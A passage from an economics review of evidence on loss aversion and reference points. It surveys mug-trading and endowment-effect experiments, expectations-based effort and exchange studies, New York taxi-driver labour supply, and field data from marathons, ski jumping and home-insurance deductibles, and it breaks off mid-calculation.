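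Experiments without a list should help, because a person who answers at random then chooses each option half of the time, which cannot produce the fourfold pattern. The results so far conflict. Wu ran one with clear instructions and simple choices between two options, and found large differences between lotteries and mirrors. In an earlier one by Ferdinand Vieider, which Oprea cites, people chose between mirrors almost exactly as they chose between lotteries.

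It is also odd that mistakes should make people look more loss averse in one experiment and less so in another. In Oprea's data, more sophisticated participants departed less from expected value overall. In the surveys by Chapman and colleagues, it was people with lower cognitive ability who accepted losing bets, while people with higher ability were more loss averse. Perhaps the direction of a mistake depends on the task. If so, loss tolerance in the general population may partly reflect mistakes too, although its stability over time and its link with gambling suggest that it is more than that.

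Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, agrees that Oprea's experiment had problems but accepts its basic finding and disputes what follows from it. Kahneman and Tversky derived their value function from general facts about perception, such as how people respond to changes in brightness and temperature, and supported it with judgements that involved no risk. They also said that departures from expected utility lead to consequences that nobody should accept on reflection. Wakker therefore argues that finding the same patterns in riskless tasks supports their theory, and that complexity helps to explain loss aversion without replacing it.

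Much of this disagreement is about the word "preference". Oprea uses it for what would serve a person, and Wakker for whatever her choices reveal. Loss aversion still describes people's choices despite the mirror results. Someone who only wants to predict those choices may not care whether a taste or a shortcut produces them, but someone advising people has to care. Suppose a client keeps refusing even bets that would win her $150 or lose her $100. If she would mind the losses as much as her refusals imply, the adviser should not try to change her mind. If she is avoiding the effort of working out what the bets are worth, each refusal costs her $25 on average and gives her nothing she wants.

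## Experiments on ownership and expectations that locate the reference point

Experiments with simple trades, such as selling a coffee mug, avoid some of the confusion found in experiments with gambles because participants do not have to weigh odds or average prizes. They also give more direct evidence about what sets the reference point. The earliest trading experiments varied what people owned, and later ones held ownership fixed and varied what people expected. Neither ownership nor expectations alone can explain all the results.

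### Mugs, pens and chocolate bars

Under the standard account, a woman who thinks a mug is worth $3 will buy one for anything less and sell one for anything more. Owning the mug makes her slightly richer, but too little to change these prices much. Surveys had long found that people ask far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, a gap that Richard Thaler named the endowment effect in 1980. But many of the survey questions were hypothetical, and people used to haggling may overstate their selling prices out of habit.

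In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) set up markets with real goods. They gave every other student in a class of 44 at Cornell University a mug that sold for $6 at the campus bookstore. Owners marked on a form the prices at which they would sell, and the other students marked the prices at which they would buy with their own money. The experimenters then announced the price that balanced supply and demand. They ran four rounds and carried out the trades from one, chosen at random.

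Chance decided who got the mugs, so owners and non-owners should have liked them equally on average, and about half of the 22 mugs should have been traded. In a typical round, about two were traded. The median owner asked for more than twice what the median buyer offered, and the gap did not shrink with practice. Trade in boxed pens reached 41% of the expected volume.

The same students had first traded tokens, which the experimenters redeemed for an amount of cash that varied by student. Theory predicted 11 trades in each round, and the students made 12, 11 and 10, so they evidently understood the rules and did not haggle out of habit. Across four experiments of this kind, trade reached 91% of the expected volume for tokens and 31% for goods.

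A mug owner might still have asked for a high price to try to push up the market price. To rule this out, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler told another 59 students that the price would be drawn at random. The median seller asked for $5.75 and the median buyer offered $2.25. The students' answers allowed six trades, while theory predicted 14 or 15.

The most informative version added a group of choosers, who did not own a mug and could take either a mug or a sum of money. The table shows the median value each group put on a mug.

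| | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 students | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
| 117 students, with price tags left on the mugs | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |

Sellers and choosers face the same decision, since both go home with either a mug or some money. The only difference is that sellers already have the mug, so differences in wealth cannot explain why they value it about twice as highly. If the sellers' reference point is owning the mug, the ratio of the two prices measures how much more heavily they weigh losses than gains. The ratio is 2.3 in one group and 2.0 in the other, close to the usual estimates from gambles.

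The evidence on buyers is less consistent. If buyers had felt the money they paid as a loss to the same degree, they would have offered about $1.40 in the first group and $1.75 in the second. The first group offered twice the predicted amount, which suggests that paying for a mug did not feel like much of a loss, but the second group offered only a little more than predicted.

The finding also matters for law, because the Coase theorem holds that if people can bargain freely, the initial legal owner of a thing does not affect who ends up with it. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler paired 70 students and gave one member of each pair a chocolate bar and the other a ticket. The ticket was worth $3 to its owner and $5 to the partner, and 29 of the 35 pairs agreed on a sale. The pairs then had unlimited time to bargain over the chocolate bar. Theory predicted 17 or 18 sales, but only seven took place.

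Jack Knetsch had already found the effect without using money. He gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, and a few minutes later offered to swap. Ericson and Fuster (2013) report in their review, *The Endowment Effect*, that 90% of those who started with the chocolate kept it, while only 11% of those who started with the mug gave it up for chocolate. In a third group that started with neither, 44% chose the chocolate. The swap is a clean test of whether ownership matters but a poor measure of how much, because a slight attachment would be enough to produce these figures if most students were nearly indifferent between the two.

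### Gifts and experienced traders

Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued that the experimenters' procedures caused much of the effect. For example, a student may see a mug from a professor as a gift and feel awkward about selling it. In 2005 Plott and Zeiler repeated the mug experiment with neutral wording and found virtually no gap between buying and selling prices. In 2007 they found that students became less willing to swap mugs and pens when the experimenters emphasised the idea of a gift, and more willing when they played it down. The token markets do not rule out this explanation, because nobody would see a token with a cash value as a gift.

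Plott and Zeiler's subjects had practised beforehand with small lotteries for real money, and Isoni, Loomes and Sugden argued that the data from those rounds may show an endowment effect after all. In *An Endowment Effect for Risk*, Sprenger (2010) described the dispute as unresolved.

John List challenged the generality of the endowment effect with field experiments in which experienced sports-card traders, unlike novices, showed little of it. Trading experience may teach people to ignore the loss of giving something up, or people who part with things easily may be more likely to become traders.

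Kőszegi and Rabin's explanation for the traders, that they expect to sell, may also cover Plott and Zeiler's subjects, who could have come to expect a trade after practising purchases and sales. The mug markets are harder to explain this way, since the students had just traded tokens and still asked for twice what others would pay. But an owner who sees only two mugs sell in each round may reasonably expect to keep hers. The trouble with the account is that almost any result can be reconciled with some expectation, because none of these experimenters had set out to control what their subjects expected.

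### Changing the chance of keeping a thing

Ericson and Fuster (2011), in *Expectations as Endowments*, gave every subject the same item and controlled expectations by varying the chance that subjects could swap it. If ownership sets the reference point, this chance should not affect their choices, because everyone owns the same thing and the choice takes effect only if a swap is possible. But subjects with little chance of swapping, who had reason to expect to go home with the item, were more likely to choose to keep it. In a second experiment, subjects with a higher chance of getting an item valued it more highly.

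Later experiments gave less support to the idea that expectations set the reference point. Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, objected that earlier designs had not treated the two goods alike, so something other than expectations might have led subjects to favour the one they already held. They treated a mug and a pen identically except for the chance of ending up with each, and did not reproduce Ericson and Fuster's result. Smith (2019), in *Lagged Beliefs and Reference-Dependent Utility*, gave subjects a high or low chance of winning an item and asked them to value it only afterwards. He also found limited support for the idea.

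Another method is to force some people to swap. Suppose a woman has a thermos and may ask to swap it for a picnic mat, but there is a 50% chance that the experimenter will swap it whatever she says. If she asks for the mat, she will certainly get it, but if she asks to keep the thermos, she is equally likely to end up with either item. A loss-averse person dislikes this uncertainty because, whichever item she gets, she will partly have expected the other. In the committed version of the Kőszegi–Rabin model, with η = 1 and λ = 1.5, she asks to keep the thermos only if it is worth at least 67% more to her than the mat. If her λ is 0.5, she enjoys the uncertainty and asks to keep the thermos even if it is worth only 60% as much as the mat.

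In *Randomizing Endowments*, Cerulli-Harms, Goette and Sprenger (2019) used 930 subjects to test the prediction that the threat of a forced swap affects people's willingness to trade. They found tentative evidence that it does, but small changes in the design altered the results.

### Working for a wage that may not come

Abeler, Falk and colleagues' *Reference Points and Effort Provision* (2009) varied students' expectations about pay. Students in Bonn counted the zeros in tables of 150 zeros and ones, for 20 cents per correct table, and could stop at any time within an hour. Before starting, each student chose one of two sealed envelopes. One contained a card granting the money earned by counting, and the other a card for a fixed payment, which was €3 for one group of 60 students and €7 for another. Students opened their envelope only after stopping work.

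In the standard account, the size of the fixed payment should not affect effort, because a student who receives it earns nothing from the work and a student who does not receive it is unaffected by its size. The status quo is also the same for both groups.

Expectations change this. Let E be what the student has earned by counting and f the fixed payment. There is a one-in-four chance that she gets E and compares it with f, and a one-in-four chance that she gets f and compares it with E. One of these comparisons is a gain and the other a loss of the same size, so with η = 1 they lower her utility on average by

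¼(λ − 1) × (the gap between E and f).

Each table she counts narrows the gap between E and f while E is below f, and widens it afterwards. With λ at 2, a 20-cent table is worth 15 cents to her below the fixed payment and 5 cents above it, compared with 10 cents if she felt no gains or losses. Raising the fixed payment from €3 to €7 therefore triples the value of each table she counts while E is between those amounts, so she should work more. If her λ were 0.5, a table would be worth 7.5 cents below the fixed payment and 12.5 cents above it, so the higher payment should make her work less.

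Students stopped at an average of €7.37 when the fixed payment was €3 and €9.22 when it was €7. The model also predicts that some students will stop exactly at the fixed payment, because the value of completing another table drops suddenly there. In the €3 group, 15% stopped at €3 and 3% at €7. In the €7 group, 2% stopped at €3 and 17% at €7.

Abeler and colleagues used a third group of 60 students to check whether the earlier students had simply fixed on a number that kept appearing on their screens. This group earned 10 cents a table for certain and had an even chance of an extra €3. The instructions mentioned €3 just as often, but these students could not change the size of a possible loss by working more or less. Only 3% of them stopped at €3.

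This is strong evidence that expectations formed within the hour can affect how hard people work, but it also suggests that the effect has limits. With λ at 3, counting past the fixed payment would be worth nothing, yet the average student in the €3 group earned more than twice that payment. Either loss aversion was mild or something else kept many of them working.

Gneezy, Goette and colleagues also changed workers' expectations in *The Limits of Expectations-Based Reference Dependence* (2017). A loss-averse worker's effort should move in only one direction as her expectations rise. They found substantial departures from this pattern, which no single value of λ can explain.

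### An endowment effect for risk

The effort results cannot show whether the reference point is a single number, as in the older theories of disappointment, or the whole distribution of what a person expected. Sprenger tested a case in which these two views make different predictions.

Sprenger divided 136 students at the University of California, San Diego, into two groups. The first group chose between a fixed certain sum and a gamble whose odds improved from row to row. The second chose between a fixed gamble and a certain sum that rose. If the fixed option serves as the reference point, a student in the first group with λ = 3 would give up a certain $10 only for at least a 50% chance of $30, although a one-in-three chance is already worth $10 on average. A student in the second group with the same λ would exchange that one-in-three chance for $10. The same preferences would therefore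 look risk-averse in the first group and risk-neutral in the second. Expected utility, prospect theory with a fixed reference point and the older disappointment theories all predict the same risk aversion in both groups.

Students who started from the gamble were close to neutral about risk, while those who started from the certain sum were three to four times as likely to be cautious. Sprenger avoided the objections to mug experiments by calling the choices "Option A" and "Option B" and never mentioning a trade. A habit of switching near the middle of the list cannot easily explain the difference either. The certain sums ranged from $6 to $26, and someone who always switched at a 50% chance of $30 would look cautious when the certain sum was $10 but bold when it was $20.

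The result favours a reference point that can itself be a gamble, but it undermines Kőszegi and Rabin's rule for choosing among self-fulfilling plans, because a person who follows their preferred plan would choose the same way whichever option stayed fixed. Sprenger suggests that people attend first to the fixed option, which then becomes their reference point. If so, changing a form's layout can alter a person's apparent attitude to risk, and the finding supports the stronger critique of stable preferences as much as the milder one.

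### Separating loss-averse from gain-seeking people

Most of these tests assumed that everyone is loss averse, which the previous section gave reasons to doubt. Experimenters therefore predicted that higher expectations would make people work harder, or that a forced swap would make them more willing to trade. Gain-seeking people, with λ below 1, should do the opposite, so an average over both types may show no effect even if expectations affect everyone in the sample.

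Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026) measured each participant's attitude to gains and losses, then changed what that participant expected. Their title, *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, refers to Stigler and Becker's claim that tastes hardly differ from one person to the next.

In the effort study, 500 students in San Diego transcribed lines of blurry Greek text. In the first stage, each student chose how many lines to do at 30 rates of pay. Ten rates were certain, such as 20 cents a line, and 20 were uncertain, such as an even chance of 10 or 30 cents. Each extra line at an uncertain rate widens the gap between the good and the bad outcome. An even chance of 10 or 30 cents is worth only 15 cents a line to a student with λ at 2, and 22.5 cents to one with λ at 0.5. A student who does fewer lines at this rate than at a certain 20 cents is therefore loss averse,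 and one who does more is gain-seeking.

In the second stage, students had a 50% chance of earning 20 cents a line and otherwise got either $20 or nothing, however much they had done. In the Low condition, the chance of $20 was 5% and the chance of nothing was 45%. In the High condition, these chances were reversed. Under the standard model, a line is worth 10 cents in both conditions. For a student with λ = 2, it is worth 6 cents in Low and 14 cents in High, and for a student with λ = 0.5, it is worth 12 cents in Low and 8 cents in High.

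Campos-Mercade and colleagues could estimate λ for 453 of the students. It averaged 1.65, which corresponds to weighing losses about 1.3 times as heavily as gains. They classified 71% as loss averse and 29% as gain-seeking, though half of the students' estimates were too imprecise to distinguish the two with confidence.

Students did about a quarter more work in High than in Low on average, which agrees with Abeler and colleagues' finding. The increase was larger for students with a higher λ, as the model predicts, but the correlation was only 0.18. Gain-seeking students worked slightly more in High on average, although the model predicts that they would work less.

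The exchange study had 1,024 students in Bonn. In the first stage, each student found one of two objects in a cubicle, such as a thermos or a picnic mat, and said how much they liked and wanted each object and which they would rather keep. No swap was on offer, so the object in front of them was the natural reference point. Of the students, 57% would have kept the object they had, compared with an expected 50% if ownership made no difference. The study classed those who strongly favoured their own object as more loss averse and those who preferred the other as more gain-seeking. By this measure, 24% were gain-seeking.

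In the second stage, the students faced two different objects. Those who had started with the thermos and the mat now faced a USB stick and a set of pens. A student who prefers the thermos may simply like thermoses, but that taste cannot predict whether they will swap a USB stick for pens.

In the second stage, students again received one of two objects and said whether they wanted to swap. In the Low condition, their choice was final. In the High condition, there was a 50% chance that the experimenter would swap the object regardless of their answer. In both conditions, 38% asked to swap. This average alone would suggest that ownership matters and expectations do not.

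The students' individual results support a different conclusion. The table gives the share who asked to swap at three values of λ, estimated from Campos-Mercade and colleagues' linear fit.

| λ in the first stage | Low (free choice) | High (50% chance of a forced swap) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 28% |
| 1.5 | 37% | 36% |
| 2.5 | 23% | 44% |

The threat of a forced swap made strongly loss-averse students more willing to trade and gain-seeking students less willing, and the two responses cancelled out. A habit of keeping whatever one has cannot explain this, because people with that habit would refuse to swap with or without the threat. The difference between conditions shows that expectations matter, and Kőszegi and Rabin's model predicts that the two types would respond in opposite directions.

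The mixture of loss-averse and loss-tolerant people helps to explain why earlier experiments disagreed. Their opposite responses shrink the average effect, so studies need many more subjects to detect it, and small studies will find it only some of the time. The mixture could also produce Gneezy and colleagues' irregular results, since the average of a rising response and a falling one can rise over one range and fall over another. This explanation is plausible but not established, because Campos-Mercade and colleagues did not reanalyse the earlier data by type. The mixture may matter even more outside universities. If about half of American adults are loss-tolerant, as Chapman and colleagues found, an experiment on the general public might find no average effect of expectations, or an effect in the opposite direction.

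### What the model still misses

Campos-Mercade and colleagues acknowledge that the Kőszegi–Rabin model does not fit all of their data. In the effort study, the change in expectations led loss-averse students to increase their effort by less than the model predicts from their λ, and gain-seeking students did not reduce theirs, although the model predicts they would. In the exchange study, the effect of a forced swap should change sign at a λ of 1, but in the data it does so at about 1.5. Measurement error probably accounts for some of this. A uniform error in measuring λ is unlikely to explain both results, because the estimates would have to be too low in the effort study and too high in the exchange study.

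In the exchange study's Low condition, students who were more loss averse swapped less often. This also conflicts with the version of the model that Campos-Mercade and colleagues used to derive their predictions, which implies no endowment effect among people who are free to choose, so loss aversion (λ) should make no difference in that condition. The result is consistent with the version that allows several self-fulfilling plans, and with a reference point that depends partly on ownership.

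The estimates of λ also have weaknesses. The share of gain-seeking students in the exchange study comes from unpaid answers to three questions, and the estimated spread of λ across students depends on an assumption about when students rate two objects equally. Campos-Mercade and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into the similarity between the two studies' distributions of λ.

They also measured λ from the San Diego students' choices between gambles. A similar proportion of students, 28%, were gain-seeking, but they were mostly different people. The two measures of λ had a correlation of only 0.09, and λ from gambles did not predict how a student responded to the High condition. Loss aversion measured with coin tosses may therefore be a poor predictor of how someone will respond to an uncertain wage, although other researchers have found correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 between loss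 aversion in gambles and the endowment effect.

### Which reference points survive

The status quo cannot be the only reference point, because Abeler and colleagues' two main groups had the same status quo but did different amounts of work, and the Bonn students all had an object in front of them in both conditions. Expectations that people brought with them cannot explain these results either, because treatments were assigned at random after they arrived. Being prominent is not enough to make a number a reference point, since almost nobody in Abeler and colleagues' third group stopped at €3. A reference point equal to the average outcome a person expects fits the effort experiments but not the results from Sprenger's two lists.

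The whole distribution of recently formed expectations is the best-supported candidate for the reference point, but it does not explain all the results by itself. In the mug experiments, owners asked for twice as much as choosers, even though both groups knew exactly what they could choose between. In Bonn, ownership still affected choices when owners faced no threat of losing what they had. Sprenger's results suggest that people may also take whichever option the experimenter presents first as their reference point.

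In their 2013 review, Ericson and Fuster conclude that loss aversion remains the best explanation of the endowment effect but may need several reference points at once. For each good, utility would then be

m(c) + η₁μ(m(c) − r₁) + η₂μ(m(c) − r₂),

where r₁ might be what the person owns and r₂ what she expects, each with its own weight. If ownership takes part of the weight, people will respond less to a change in expectations, which is what happened in San Diego. It would still not explain why the gain-seeking students worked slightly more in High.

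Adding a second reference point also makes the model's predictions less constrained, because they then depend on how much weight each reference point gets, and the weights may differ between mugs and wages. Experimenters can estimate the weights by changing ownership and expectations separately, but economists who have only records of what people bought, sold and earned usually have to assume them.

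## Records of real decisions by drivers, runners, job seekers and insurance buyers

Experimenters can control the reference point by telling people what to expect, but their experiments usually last about an hour and involve small sums. People may decide differently when choosing how long to work or how much insurance to buy. DellaVigna (2009), in *Psychology and Economics: Evidence from the Field*, gives reasons why departures from the standard account could be either smaller or larger outside experiments. People who decide repeatedly in a market adjust to its incentives or move to settings that suit them, which should make the departures smaller. But firms can profit from making them larger, and people buy a house or choose a pension too rarely to learn much. Adamo and Cantarella (2026), in *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't*, compared how the same online workers responded to changes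 in pay in an emoji-counting experiment and in their actual work, and found very different behaviour.

Records of real decisions avoid that problem, but the analyst has to guess the reference point, and a wrong guess can hide reference dependence or make it appear where there is none. Pay and prices also rarely change at random, so something else may explain why behaviour changed with them. Economists have argued over both difficulties for almost thirty years in studies of New York's taxi drivers.

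### Taxi drivers who went home early on good days

A New York driver who leases a cab typically pays a fixed fee for a 12-hour shift, keeps the fares and stops when he likes. One day's takings hardly change his lifetime wealth, so the standard account implies that he should work longer on days when he earns more per hour. A driver with a daily target of $200 does the opposite, working ten hours when he earns $20 an hour and eight when he earns $25. He makes $400 in 18 hours over the two days, but would have made $410 in the same time by working eight hours on the slow day and ten on the good one. Loss aversion could explain the target, because a dollar is worth more to him below it than above it.

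Economists measure this behaviour by the wage elasticity, the percentage change in hours for each 1% rise in hourly earnings. A strict target earner has an elasticity of −1.

In *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997) used drivers' handwritten trip sheets to estimate how shift length varied with average hourly earnings. Across three samples of 70 to 1,044 shifts, the estimated elasticities ranged from −0.62 to −0.19, meaning that shifts tended to be shorter when hourly earnings were higher.

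Errors in recording hours could explain part of this negative relationship between hourly earnings and hours worked. Suppose a driver makes $200 in ten hours, or $20 an hour. If his sheet shows nine hours, he seems to have earned $22.22 an hour, and if it shows 11, he seems to have earned $18.18. This effect, known as division bias, makes long shifts look badly paid even if drivers ignore their earnings. To correct for it, Camerer and colleagues predicted each driver's hourly earnings from those of other drivers on the same day. In the two larger samples the elasticities then became more negative, between −1.31 and −0.93. Inexperienced drivers averaged about −1. It looked as if drivers, especially new ones, worked to a daily target.

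### Farber's objections and a reply from Crawford and Meng

Henry Farber, a labour economist, pointed out that measuring a day's wage by other drivers' earnings still leaves problems in testing for income targets. On a holiday that many drivers want to spend at home, shifts are short and the drivers still working earn more per hour, so hours and hourly earnings move in opposite directions even if no driver has a target. Hourly earnings also vary a good deal within a day, so there may be no single daily wage for drivers to respond to.

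In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005), Farber therefore studied whether drivers stopped or looked for another fare after each trip. If one day's income matters little, this choice should depend much more on hours worked than on money earned. He found that an extra $100 raised the chance of stopping after eight and a half hours by about 1.1 percentage points, from a base of nearly 15%, an effect that could easily be due to chance. This undermined the first study but did not refute it, because Farber's sample was also small and could not rule out an effect almost four times as large.

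Farber's next paper, *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply* (2008), estimated drivers' income targets. He found signs that a driver may have a target on a given day, but it varied substantially from day to day, and most shifts ended before the driver reached it. He concluded that targets played no important role.

Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng (2011) reanalysed Farber's data with drivers' expectations as the reference point. This allows the target to vary from day to day, because a driver may expect to earn more on a Friday than on a Monday. They took each driver's average for that day of the week as his expectation, and gave him a target for hours as well as income, so that working longer than usual also counted as a loss. Which target has more influence on when he stops depends on the day. An average over all days can therefore show a strong effect of hours and a weak effect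 of income, as Farber had found, even though drivers care about both. The estimated weight on losses was about twice the weight on gains.

Adding an hours target rescued reference dependence but made it harder to test. A driver who usually stops after nine hours may dislike exceeding a target, or he may have promised to be home for dinner, which standard theory can also explain. Only the income target separates the two theories.

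### Every trip in New York

New York later required taxis to record each trip electronically, which gave Farber the records of every driver from 2009 to 2013. Farber (2014), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, analysed about five million shifts by a random sample of 8,802 drivers.

Henry Farber found that New York cab drivers earned no more per hour in the rain. Cabs had passengers for 4.8% more of the time, but traffic was slower. Drivers would therefore not have reached their earnings targets sooner and gone home, which is a popular explanation for the shortage of cabs in wet weather. About 7% fewer cabs were on the road, probably because driving in the rain is unpleasant.

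Farber then repeated the 1997 analysis. When he compared each driver's hours with that driver's own hourly earnings, he found an elasticity of −0.10, much nearer zero than the old figures, perhaps because electronic records contain fewer errors. When he predicted each driver's earnings from those of other drivers, as Camerer and colleagues had, he found an elasticity of +0.59, which means that the average driver works about 6% longer on a day when hourly earnings are 10% higher. This estimate still has the weakness that Farber had identified in the earlier work. But days on which many drivers would rather stay home should push the estimate down, so his positive result is more reliable than their negative one.

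In the Kőszegi–Rabin model, only surprises should produce target earning, since a driver who expects a busy evening plans for it. Farber calculated that about seven-eighths of the variation in hourly earnings was either permanent or predictable from the hour, the day and the season, which leaves little for targets to explain. The model also predicts that targets should show most clearly when surprises are small. By Farber's formula, a driver who weighs losses 1.5 times as heavily as gains, and whose elasticity would otherwise be 0.5, should behave as a strict target earner whenever the day's wage is between about 6% below and 8% above what he expected. (Farber prints a range about twice as wide, which his formula gives only for an elasticity of 2.) Roughly nine days in ten fell within the narrower range. Yet on the half of days when earnings were closest to expectations, the elasticity was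 +0.38, rather than the −1 that strict target earning implies.

This is strong evidence that the typical driver does not work to a fixed daily target. But in the published version of the study, Farber still found negative elasticities for a third of day-shift drivers and a seventh of night-shift drivers, so the question remained open.

### A target that moves during the shift

Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, examined when during a shift drivers earned their money. A driver with a fixed target and a driver with no target should both treat a dollar earned in the first hour the same as a dollar earned in the eighth.

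Thakral and Tô re-examined whether New York taxi drivers stopped work after each trip, using all of the roughly 173 million trips of 2013. Their method allowed tiredness to develop differently for each driver, and the effects of location, weather and time of day to change over the shift. After eight and a half hours of work, a driver has a 13.2% chance of stopping after a trip. Earning 10% more than usual in total, about $26, raises that chance to about 13.6%. The chance rises to about 14.5% if the extra $26 came in the eighth hour, but money earned in the first four hours has little or no effect.

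Thakral and Tô explain this with a reference point that catches up with events:

new reference point = θ × old reference point + (1 − θ) × current expectation,

updated after each trip. If θ is 1, the target stays fixed all day. If θ is 0, it adjusts at once, no surprise ever counts as a gain, and the driver behaves as the standard account predicts. Their estimates imply that the reference point absorbs about 40% of a surprise within an hour and about 90% within four. Suppose a driver expects $270 and takes $50 more than he expected in a single hour. An hour later his target has risen by about $20, so he is still $30 nearer to it than he would have been. After four hours he is only $5 nearer.

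Drivers respond to income, as Camerer and colleagues thought, but only to recent income, so a test that adds up the whole day's earnings finds a weak effect, as Farber did. The effect is modest. Ten more minutes of driving raises the chance of stopping by over 7%, more than twice as much as a 10% rise in the day's takings does. But explaining even this effect as a standard income effect would require a coefficient of risk aversion above 100.

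Thakral and Tô checked several other explanations for why drivers stopped after high recent earnings. Stopping would make sense if business were about to slacken, but high earnings tended to continue. Lack of cash is an unlikely cause, because drivers who owned their cabs responded more strongly than others. Inexperience did not explain it either. Because a busy hour might be more tiring, they also isolated the part of earnings that came from faster traffic, measured by the speed of nearby cabs, and found that recent earnings still mattered.

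Selection during the shift is harder to rule out. Some drivers start the day tired. They go home after a few poor hours, leaving mostly fresh drivers on the road, but after a few good hours many of them are still working and about to quit. High earnings would then come before quitting even if no driver had a target, and under some conditions the link would be strongest for recent earnings. Good traffic keeps tired drivers at work just as good luck does, so the check with nearby cabs would not remove this effect.

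Estimates from the same 2013 trips also depend greatly on the reference point the analyst assumes. For each assumed reference point, the table gives Thakral and Tô's estimate of how heavily drivers weigh losses relative to gains.

| Assumed reference point for income | Weight on losses relative to gains |
|---|---|
| The driver's average over all shifts | 1.5 |
| His usual income for that day of the week, fixed for the shift | 2.0 |
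| His expectation at the end of the previous trip | 2.1 |
| His usual income, adjusting gradually | 2.6 |
| As above, with a range of possible incomes in place of one figure | 5.2 |

Every version fits better than a model without loss aversion, so the conclusion that drivers are loss averse is better supported than any estimate of how loss averse they are.

### Changing pay by a coin toss

Experiments that randomise pay in real jobs avoid the worst of these problems, and their results mostly go against simple income targets. Swiss bicycle messengers on a higher commission worked more overall but put less effort into each hour, a drop that Ernst Fehr and Lorenz Goette attributed to loss aversion. Uber drivers also worked more when Joshua Angrist and colleagues raised their share of the fare. Andersen, Brandon and colleagues (2014), in *Toward an Understanding of Reference-Dependent Labor Supply*,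 found that vendors in an Indian market worked longer for a higher hourly wage, while an unexpected windfall did not change their hours. The windfall result is evidence against a fixed daily target, but Thakral and Tô point out that it is compatible with a target that adjusts before the end of the day.

The newest of these experiments took place in Stockholm, where homeless and precariously housed people sell a street paper on commission. Ekman, Jakobsson and Kotsadam (2026), in *Labor Supply among Homeless Street-Paper Sellers*, assigned 109 sellers by coin toss to get a 25% bonus on electronic sales of one month's issue or to get the bonus a month later. With the bonus, a seller aiming for a fixed monthly income would have sold about 20% fewer copies. Sellers with the bonus sold 21% more than those without it, about 134 copies compared with 111.

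The size of this effect is uncertain. Without the largest seller in the sample, the estimate falls by half and could be due to chance. Sellers who were waiting for their own bonus may have held back in the first month, and the extra cash may have helped people who have to buy copies before they can sell them. But none of the checks suggests that sellers cut back as target earners would.

Ekman and colleagues also analysed sales from before the experiment in the way that others had analysed taxi records. They found a large negative elasticity, which at face value would mean that the sellers were target earners, but most of it came from division bias. The elasticity shrank towards zero when they used the weather to predict earnings, although the weather was a poor predictor. Sellers also tended to work more the day after good sales. A negative elasticity from records like those of the 1990s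 taxi drivers is therefore weak evidence that the drivers had targets, though this does not prove that they had none.

### Marathon runners and round numbers

Some records show where people set their reference points. Eric Allen, Patricia Dechow, Devin Pope and George Wu (2017) collected almost 9.8 million marathon finishing times. The times pile up just before round numbers such as four hours, whereas they would form a smooth curve if runners cared only about speed. A loss-averse runner has more reason to work hard up to her goal than beyond it, like the Bonn students who stopped exactly at the fixed payment.

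Allen and colleagues concluded that neither rewards for round times, which would be the standard explanation, nor pacesetters, nor the influence of other runners could explain the pattern. Many races provide pacesetters who aim for round finishing times, and the Boston Marathon admits most runners by qualifying time. But Boston's standards vary with age and sex, and most people who finish near four hours don't qualify for anything by doing so. Part of the pattern comes from planning, and part from runners adjusting their effort near the finish, when they can see whether they will make the round time.

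The bunching of finish times is strong evidence that a goal can serve as a reference point even when nothing else depends on meeting it. It is less clear that loss aversion is the reason. A runner may simply enjoy being able to say that she ran a marathon in under four hours, which she can say at 3:59:59 but not at 4:00:01. That jump in satisfaction would also make times bunch, even if she weighed losses and gains equally.

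### A cutoff that ski jumpers could see

If round numbers act as reference points because they are easy to notice, less noticeable numbers should have weaker effects. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2025) tested this in *Varying reference-point salience*, using men's World Cup ski jumping. Fifty jumpers qualify for the main event, and the best 30 after its first round advance to the final and the prize money. Qualifying rank does not count towards who advances, but a jumper who qualified 30th may expect to reach the final, while one who qualified 31st may expect to miss it.

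Until 2016–17, the season's ten leading jumpers qualified automatically, so a jumper listed 20th in the qualifying round was really 30th and had to add ten to work out his place. From the next season everyone had to qualify, so the jumper in 30th place saw the number 30. Jumpers knew the rules in both periods, and only the display changed.

After the change, jumpers who had qualified 30th were 30 percentage points more likely to advance than those who had qualified 31st. Before it, the gap was 7.5 points and could have been chance. Ability is an unlikely cause, because jumpers with neighbouring ranks are about equally good and nobody can aim for an exact rank. Judges might favour men with a better qualifying rank, but the gap also appeared in jump length, which the judges do not score.

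Each of these comparisons uses only about 100 jumps, though, so a gap that is clear in one period and unclear in the other may reflect noise. Krumer and colleagues compared the two periods directly, using a wider range of ranks, and found that the gap had grown by 18 to 22 points, an increase of borderline statistical significance.

The direction of the effect is also a problem for the theory. Golfers putt better when trying to avoid falling behind par than when trying to beat it, which economists explain by saying that people work harder to escape a loss. Krumer and colleagues explain the opposite pattern, in which the male jumpers just inside the cutoff do better, by saying that these jumpers have more to lose. Loss aversion can explain both patterns, and confidence can also explain the jumpers' results.

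If the finding holds up, it matters for anyone who infers reference points from records. Two people with the same information and the same prospects may have different reference points because one saw 20 on a scoreboard and the other saw 30.

### Paying too much for a lower deductible

Buyers of home insurance choose a deductible, the part of each claim that they pay themselves. Justin Sydnor (2010) studied 50,000 policies from an American insurer. A typical household paid about $100 a year to lower its deductible from $1,000 to $500. Fewer than 5% of households made a claim in a year, so the extra cover was worth less than $25 on average. If households cared only about final wealth, they would have to be implausibly averse to risk to make this choice, for the reasons Rabin gave about small bets.

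A household might overestimate its chance of making a claim, but a risk-neutral household would have to believe the chance was 20%, more than four times the real one, for the cover to be worth $100. A household might also be short of cash, but if it chose the higher deductible and saved the $100 each year, it would have the extra $500 within five years and would need it on average less than once in 20 years. Sydnor thought that a form of prospect theory could explain the choices better, though his records contain households' choices and claims but not their beliefs.

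How much can loss aversion explain? In the committed version of the Kőszegi–Rabin model, an expected premium does not feel like a loss but a claim does. With η = 1, λ = 3 and a 5% chance of a claim larger than $1,000, a buyer will pay up to

0.05 × 500 + 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 500 = $72.50

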